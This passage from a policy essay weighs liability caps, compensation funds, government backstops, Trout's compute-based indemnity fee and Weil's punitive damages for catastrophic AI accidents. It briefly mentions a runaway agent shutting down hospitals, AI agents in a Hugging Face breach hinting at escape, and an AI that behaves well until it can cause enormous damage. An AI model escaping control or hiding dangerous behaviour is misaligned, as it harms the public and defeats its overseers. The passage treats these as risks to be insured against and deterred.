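If courts applied the law of each victim's home state, one state's liability protection would cover only a small share of the claims from a nationwide accident. Illinois has just under 4 percent of the American population, so if the $10 billion accident affected every state in proportion to its population, SB 3444 would protect the developer from less than $400 million of claims. The Future of Life Institute's bill would cover harm to residents of any state that passed it. If Indiana passed it, the same company could be immune for harm to Illinois residents and strictly liable for harm to Indiana residents.

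Only Congress could offer reliable protection, and the federal proposals differ. The RISE Act would narrow developers' liability, while the AI LEAD Act and Senator Blackburn's discussion draft would stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract. Anthropic's draft bill sets thresholds for when a judge may block a model, but those thresholds do not determine the developer's liability.

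SB 3444 would also expire if Congress passed overlapping requirements for frontier developers, whether or not the federal law protected them from liability. A federal law that required safety reports but gave no such protection would therefore end the immunity in Illinois, and developers would still have to publish the reports.

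## Who pays for losses above the cap

A $100 billion accident would leave $39 billion unpaid under the six-developer fund. The victims bear that loss unless the law assigns it to their own insurers, the other developers or taxpayers.

| Who bears the $39 billion | Legal route | Effect on developers' care | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Courts reduce their awards | No reason to prevent harm above the cap | Victims neither created the risk nor profited from it |
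| Victims' insurers | Insurers pay claims and can't recover the money | The same | People without insurance get nothing extra |
| Other developers | The law imposes a further levy | Rivals have a reason to watch one another | Careful companies pay for a careless one |
| Taxpayers | Congress votes the money, before or after the accident | None, unless developers pay a fee that tracks their risk | The public pays for a private company's accident |

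### Victims and their insurers

If a court cut every award equally, a hospital that lost $50 million would receive $30.5 million. The court could instead rank the claims, as it would after a large American reactor accident. If claims for deaths and injuries totaled $20 billion and came first, those claimants would be paid in full, and everyone else would get 51 cents on the dollar.

Some victims have insurance of their own. An insurer that pays a claim can normally sue whoever caused the loss, but a liability cap limits what it recovers. Suppose victims' insurance covers $45 billion of the $100 billion in losses, and the law makes insurers wait until the fund has paid for uninsured losses. The fund's $61 billion would cover the other $55 billion in full, leaving $6 billion for the insurers, who would bear the whole $39 billion shortfall.

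This is a reasonable result because insurers can spread the loss over many customers and years. They can also charge less to a hospital that keeps offline backups, which reduce the harm from an accident. But they have no influence over the developer. If they respond by excluding AI from their policies, victims will again bear the shortfall.

### Other developers and taxpayers

If the six developers split the other $39 billion equally, each would owe $6.5 billion on top of its $10 billion premium. Congress could write this levy into law before an accident or impose it afterwards, as Price-Anderson allows it to do with reactor owners. Developers who know about the levy in advance have a reason to watch one another, which is the purpose of Friedman's proposal. If Congress waits until after the accident, the levy can't make anyone more careful beforehand, and some developers may have left the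 business.

Taxpayers could cover the shortfall for about $115 per American. Tran objects that the public would then bear the losses while companies kept the profits. Tran finds much more support among legal scholars for compensating AI victims without proof of fault than for making the state pay. An exception is when the government takes part in the risky activity, for example by deploying the system.

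The government could also pay victims immediately and make developers repay it, as Japan did after Fukushima. Repaying a $39 billion loan over 20 years would cost each of six developers $325 million a year before interest. Taxpayers would lose nothing, provided that the developers stayed in business.

### Victims abroad

Suppose half of the $100 billion loss falls outside the United States. If the fund paid only American victims, it would cover their full $50 billion and have $11 billion left over, while foreign victims would get nothing. This would be unfair to the foreign victims, who had no more influence over the developer than Americans did.

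Excluding foreign victims from the fund would also undermine the cap. A French court could apply French law, ignore the American cap and order the developer to pay in full. American courts might refuse to enforce that judgment, but the victims could still seize the developer's property in France. An insurer would therefore have to plan for claims above the cap. Including foreign victims is partly a way to persuade other governments to respect the cap.

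Under nuclear treaties, governments cover some losses beyond private insurance, but on a small scale. Tran describes three layers under the Paris Convention, with at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country where the accident happened and €300 million from the member states together. The €1.5 billion total would cover less than 2 percent of a $100 billion loss. Until the late 1980s the Paris and Vienna conventions operated separately, so an accident in a country that belonged to one did not automatically create liability to victims in a country that belonged to the other.

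Governments also argued over whether a careful country should pay for another's mistakes, and whether a country with little or no nuclear industry should contribute at all. Similar arguments seem likely over AI, because nearly all frontier developers are in a few countries. A treaty that required every member to provide €500 million would exclude many poor countries.

COVAX, the international programme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, is a better model for reaching victims. People with serious side effects could claim compensation without proving fault, even in conflict zones or countries with weak courts. Donors funded the compensation through a small levy on each dose. An AI version could charge developers based on their foreign sales. However, serious vaccine injuries are rare and a doctor can examine them, whereas an AI accident could produce millions of claims for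 lost business.

### How the United States backs terrorism insurance

After the September 2001 attacks, insurers largely stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which makes the government a reinsurer. InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) explains that commercial property and casualty insurers must offer terrorism cover, although customers don't have to buy it. After an attack, the Treasury would reimburse the insurers for part of what they paid.

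| Part of the scheme | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism, and insured losses for the year exceed $200 million |
| Insurer's deductible | 20 percent of its premiums in the covered types of insurance in the previous year |
| Federal share | 80 percent of an insurer's losses above its deductible |
| Overall limit | $100 billion of insured losses a year |
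| Recoupment | Surcharges on commercial insurance policies after the attack |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027 |

An insurer with $5 billion of premiums, for example, has a $1 billion deductible. If it owed $3 billion after an attack, the government would pay $1.6 billion and the insurer $1.4 billion. If total losses exceed $100 billion, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay the excess, so policyholders bear it.

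The recoupment rule requires the Treasury to recover money from policyholders if insurers have borne less than a set amount. That amount was about $41 billion in 2020 and rises with insurers' premiums. The Treasury takes this amount or the total insured loss, whichever is smaller, subtracts what insurers have borne, and collects 140 percent of the difference. The next table uses a hypothetical set amount of $50 billion and hypothetical deductibles.

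| | $39 billion attack | $100 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Deductibles of the affected insurers | $14 billion | $30 billion |
| Government pays | $20 billion | $56 billion |
| Insurers pay in total | $19 billion | $44 billion |
| Compulsory surcharges on policyholders | $28 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Government's final result | Gains $8 billion | Loses $47.6 billion |

The Treasury may also choose to recover more than the compulsory amount. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy. That description fits the larger attack much better than the smaller one, after which policyholders would repay more than the government had spent. But insurers pay nothing in advance for the protection, and the surcharge would also fall on policyholders who had never bought terrorism cover.

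Unlike the launch indemnity, the terrorism programme doesn't need Congress to vote money after an attack, because the law has already approved the spending. But it pays only for certified attacks. Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* reports that an act must cause at least $5 million of losses to qualify. The House's bill would raise this to $10 million from 2029, and would make the Treasury publish a notice within 30 days of starting to consider whether to certify an attack.

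America's terrorism reinsurance programme would not cover most AI accidents. The law defines terrorism as an attempt to coerce the public or influence the government, so a runaway AI agent that shut down hospitals by mistake would not qualify. A terrorist attack using an AI model might, but the government reinsures only what insurers' policies cover. Snape (2026) warns in *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop* that exclusions and uncertainty over cyberterrorism could leave businesses exposed.

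### Should the government promise the money in advance?

The best argument for an explicit government backstop is that the government will probably pay anyway. Congress set up a compensation fund within days of the September 2001 attacks, and Japan rescued the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant. Trout and colleagues argue that no government can credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster. If so, developers already have some free protection, and an explicit scheme would at least let the government charge for it.

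A government that commits itself early can also demand security measures and transparency in return. It could give insurers summary results from classified tests of whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, which no private evaluator could produce. If a developer broke the government's conditions, the government should still pay the victims and recover the money from the developer. Otherwise, victims would lose their compensation because of a breach they couldn't have prevented.

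A backstop may also stop insurers from withdrawing cover after a disaster. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the September 2001 attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, only $56 billion of it from deaths and property damage. They warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output. However, they attribute most of the additional cost in 2001 to fear among consumers, which a backstop would have done little to reduce. Trout and colleagues also include insurers and brokers, who would benefit from public reinsurance.

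The case against a backstop depends partly on who receives the money. A cap already limits what a developer owes and weakens its incentive to take care, so paying victims for losses above the cap gives the developer no further protection. Cheap public reinsurance is more harmful, because it lowers the higher premiums that a risky developer would otherwise pay. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism programme has created moral hazard. Hospitals might also buy less insurance if they expected the government to rescue them.

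Opponents can also point to how long these schemes last. Congress meant the terrorism programme to run for three years but has renewed it four times. The programme has never paid a claim. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it until 2034, and on 28 September the Senate unanimously approved its own extension (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two bills set different thresholds, so the chambers still had to agree on one version (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

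Businesses lobby to keep a backstop they rely on. BOMA International (2026), which represents owners of commercial buildings, says a two-week lapse in the terrorism insurance backstop around New Year 2015 put some borrowers in technical default because their loans required terrorism cover. BOMA has an interest in keeping the backstop, but its account explains why such programmes rarely end when they are due to expire.

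Expiry dates have still been useful, because Congress has used renewals to shift more of the cost to insurers. In 2003 an insurer's deductible was 7 percent of its premiums, and the government paid 90 percent of losses above it. The deductible is now 20 percent, and the government pays 80 percent of losses above it. The original law for an AI backstop could include a schedule of similar changes, so that the private share would grow unless Congress voted to stop it.

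### Trout's compulsory indemnity

The terrorism programme charges nothing before an attack, so it gives nobody a financial reason to prevent one. Trout proposes an AI Disaster Insurance Program that would charge developers a fee for every large training run. In return, the government would cover losses that private insurers can't. He prefers a direct indemnity to reinsurance because the government could then charge developers without going through an insurer.

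Developers would have to join if they trained a model above a threshold of effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A government agency would estimate the cost of different disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate their probabilities in a yearly survey. Anyone who wanted to train a frontier model would first have to answer the latest survey.

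Suppose the program covers the $39 billion above the six-developer fund, and the experts estimate, on average, a 0.5 percent chance that a model will cause such an accident. The fee would be 0.5 percent of $39 billion, or $195 million. If better safety methods halved the estimate, the fee would fall to $97.5 million.

A fee based on each developer's precautions could greatly improve safety. Under the fund alone, a developer risks only $10 billion if its model causes an accident, and it spends nothing on safety. If it trained one such model a year and paid an accurate fee for the other $39 billion, it would act as if it had $49 billion at stake. On the invented safety curve used earlier, it would then spend about $179 million a year on safety, and the chance of an accident would fall from 1 percent to 0.41 percent.

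But Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute. If two developers used the same amount, the careless one would pay no more than the careful one. Like Friedman's risk formula, a compute-based fee would affect developers' activity more than their care. But it would improve on the old nuclear indemnity's flat fee per megawatt, which never changed with new evidence about risk. Trout also mentions "individualized" fees, without explaining how the agency would adjust them.

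### Would the experts answer honestly?

Nobody can check an expert's estimate of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Trout would therefore pay the experts through the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

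Suppose 40 percent of experts say that the risk is at least 1 percent, but the typical prediction was that only 20 percent would. That answer scores the base-2 logarithm of 40/20, which is 1 point. The other answer has a share of 60 percent against a predicted 80, and scores −0.42. At $10,000 a point, the first group gains $10,000 each and the second loses about $4,200. (The full method also scores people's predictions.)

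An expert benefits from answering honestly because, if she has evidence of danger, she has reason to think others have seen similar evidence. She should therefore expect her answer to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. This incentive holds only if she thinks most of the others will be honest too.

A developer has a much larger financial interest in the result. If the fee depended on the average of 100 answers, a developer that answered zero instead of 0.5 percent would save about $2 million on its own fee. The survey would have to pay roughly $2 million a point to outweigh that saving, and few university researchers would join a survey that might cost them $800,000.

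Trout's better solution is to exclude each developer's answer when calculating that developer's fee. If all six developers still agreed to answer zero, and the other 94 experts answered 0.5 percent, each fee would fall by only 5 percent, to $185 million. Trout would also fine colluders and reward whistleblowers.

A developer could still exaggerate the danger to make its rivals pay more. If five rivals each claimed a 10 percent risk, the sixth developer's fee would almost double, to $382 million. Using the median answer would prevent this, because five extreme answers out of 99 would barely change the median.

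Public information is a harder problem. If a newspaper poll had already shown that 40 percent of experts would give the high estimate, everyone would predict 40 percent. Both answers would then score zero, and the reward for honesty would disappear. Trout would ban participants from running their own polls just before the survey, but he couldn't stop other people from publishing theirs, and his paper already cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers.

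The truth serum can reveal what experts believe, but even completely honest experts may be wrong because they lack accident data. If their answer were 0.01 percent, the fee would be $3.9 million, and at 5 percent it would be $1.95 billion. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout would use the fees to help pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would top up their contributions through quadratic financing. The formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum to get the project's total funding. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. If one developer gave $4 million and was the only contributor, the government would add nothing.

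This favours research that several developers find useful but each might otherwise leave to the others. It also creates an opportunity for fraud, because a developer could collect the $12 million by dividing its $4 million among four subsidiaries. The agency would therefore have to know who owned every contributor.

Money spent on research is no longer available for victims. If six developers each paid $195 million, they would contribute $1.17 billion a year, and even if the government saved it all, collecting $39 billion would take 33 years. Trout's program is therefore better understood as a tax on risk, combined with a promise that taxpayers will pay for a disaster. He would include an expiry date or make developers take on more of the risk over time.

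### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil would instead make developers pay through the courts. In Noema, he gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, which would leave its developer unable to pay the damages. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes imposing this liability earlier, through punitive damages after a smaller accident that revealed a risk too large for anyone to insure.

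Suppose a developer releases an AI agent with a flaw that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion. The same flaw has a 1-in-20 chance of causing a smaller accident that costs $50 million. For the developer to expect to pay that $1 billion, a court would have to award $20 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened.

Trout objects that this use of punitive damages has no precedent and may violate the constitutional right to due process. The $20 billion award is 400 times the victims' actual loss. In 2003 the Supreme Court said few awards of ten times the loss or more would be constitutional. An award of nine times the loss would be $450 million here, so the developer would expect to pay $22.5 million, about 2 percent of the missing $1 billion. The Court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant's conduct could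 have caused, which supports Weil, but a jury would still have to guess at that harm.

Trout also doubts that courts could find small accidents that reliably indicate uninsurable risks. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, a jury would have had to decide how much the agents' behaviour revealed about the chance of a far worse escape. Juries could reach very different answers, and Trout thinks developers would learn little from such awards about which precautions to take.

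Weil answers part of this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He accepts that developers might prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely, so he would base the award on how closely the two risks move together. An accident should lead to a large award if the precautions that halve its chance also halve the chance of a catastrophe, and to little or no award if they leave a catastrophe just as likely. This is the right principle, but it requires the evidence that Trout thinks courts won't have. Weil hopes safety researchers will help supply it, as he explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*.

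He makes a larger concession in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, where he says that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce such warnings. An AI system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would never cause the smaller accident his proposal depends on.

The $20 billion award also brings back the judgment-proof problem, because a developer with only $2 billion could not pay it. Weil recognises the need for insurance, and the notice for a talk he gave at Harvard College (2026) lists insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. However, many states restrict insurance for punitive damages, and Trout thinks one company could buy at most about $20 billion of coverage for any risk.

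Trout's fee has a clear advantage over Weil's rule when developers are overconfident. A developer that put the chance of the smaller accident at 1 in 200 would expect to pay only $100 million under Weil's rule, but an accurate fee would still cost it $1 billion. The advantage of Weil's rule is that a court examines a real accident and internal records that a survey would never cover. A government could use both, as long as courts deducted the fees a developer had already paid for the same risk.

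### Losses that nobody could compensate

A loss of $39 billion is small for the US government, but a $10 trillion loss would be about twice what it collects in a year. The government could borrow some of the money, though a catastrophe on that scale would also damage the economy it taxes to repay the debt. An engineered pandemic could plausibly cost $10 trillion, judging by the $16 trillion estimate for COVID-19 that Friedman cites.

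If an AI system killed everyone, there would be no one left to compensate, no court to award damages and no government to pay them. Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof against such a risk. Unlimited liability, a larger fund or a public guarantee would therefore compensate no one, and would not deter a developer beforehand, because the developer would never have to pay.

Only costs that fall on the developer before the catastrophe can affect its behaviour. Trout's fee falls on the developer beforehand, and so do Weil's punitive damages if a smaller accident comes first. Where the risk is extinction, spending the fees on safety research makes more sense than saving them for victims.

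A fee for this risk would vary enormously with the experts' estimates of its probability. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would count as a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. The fee for a training run with a 1-in-a-million chance of causing them would be $3.4 billion. At 1 in 10,000, it would be $340 billion, which would in effect ban the model. A regulator that believed the 1-in-10,000 estimate could refuse to permit the training run without putting a dollar value on everyone's life.
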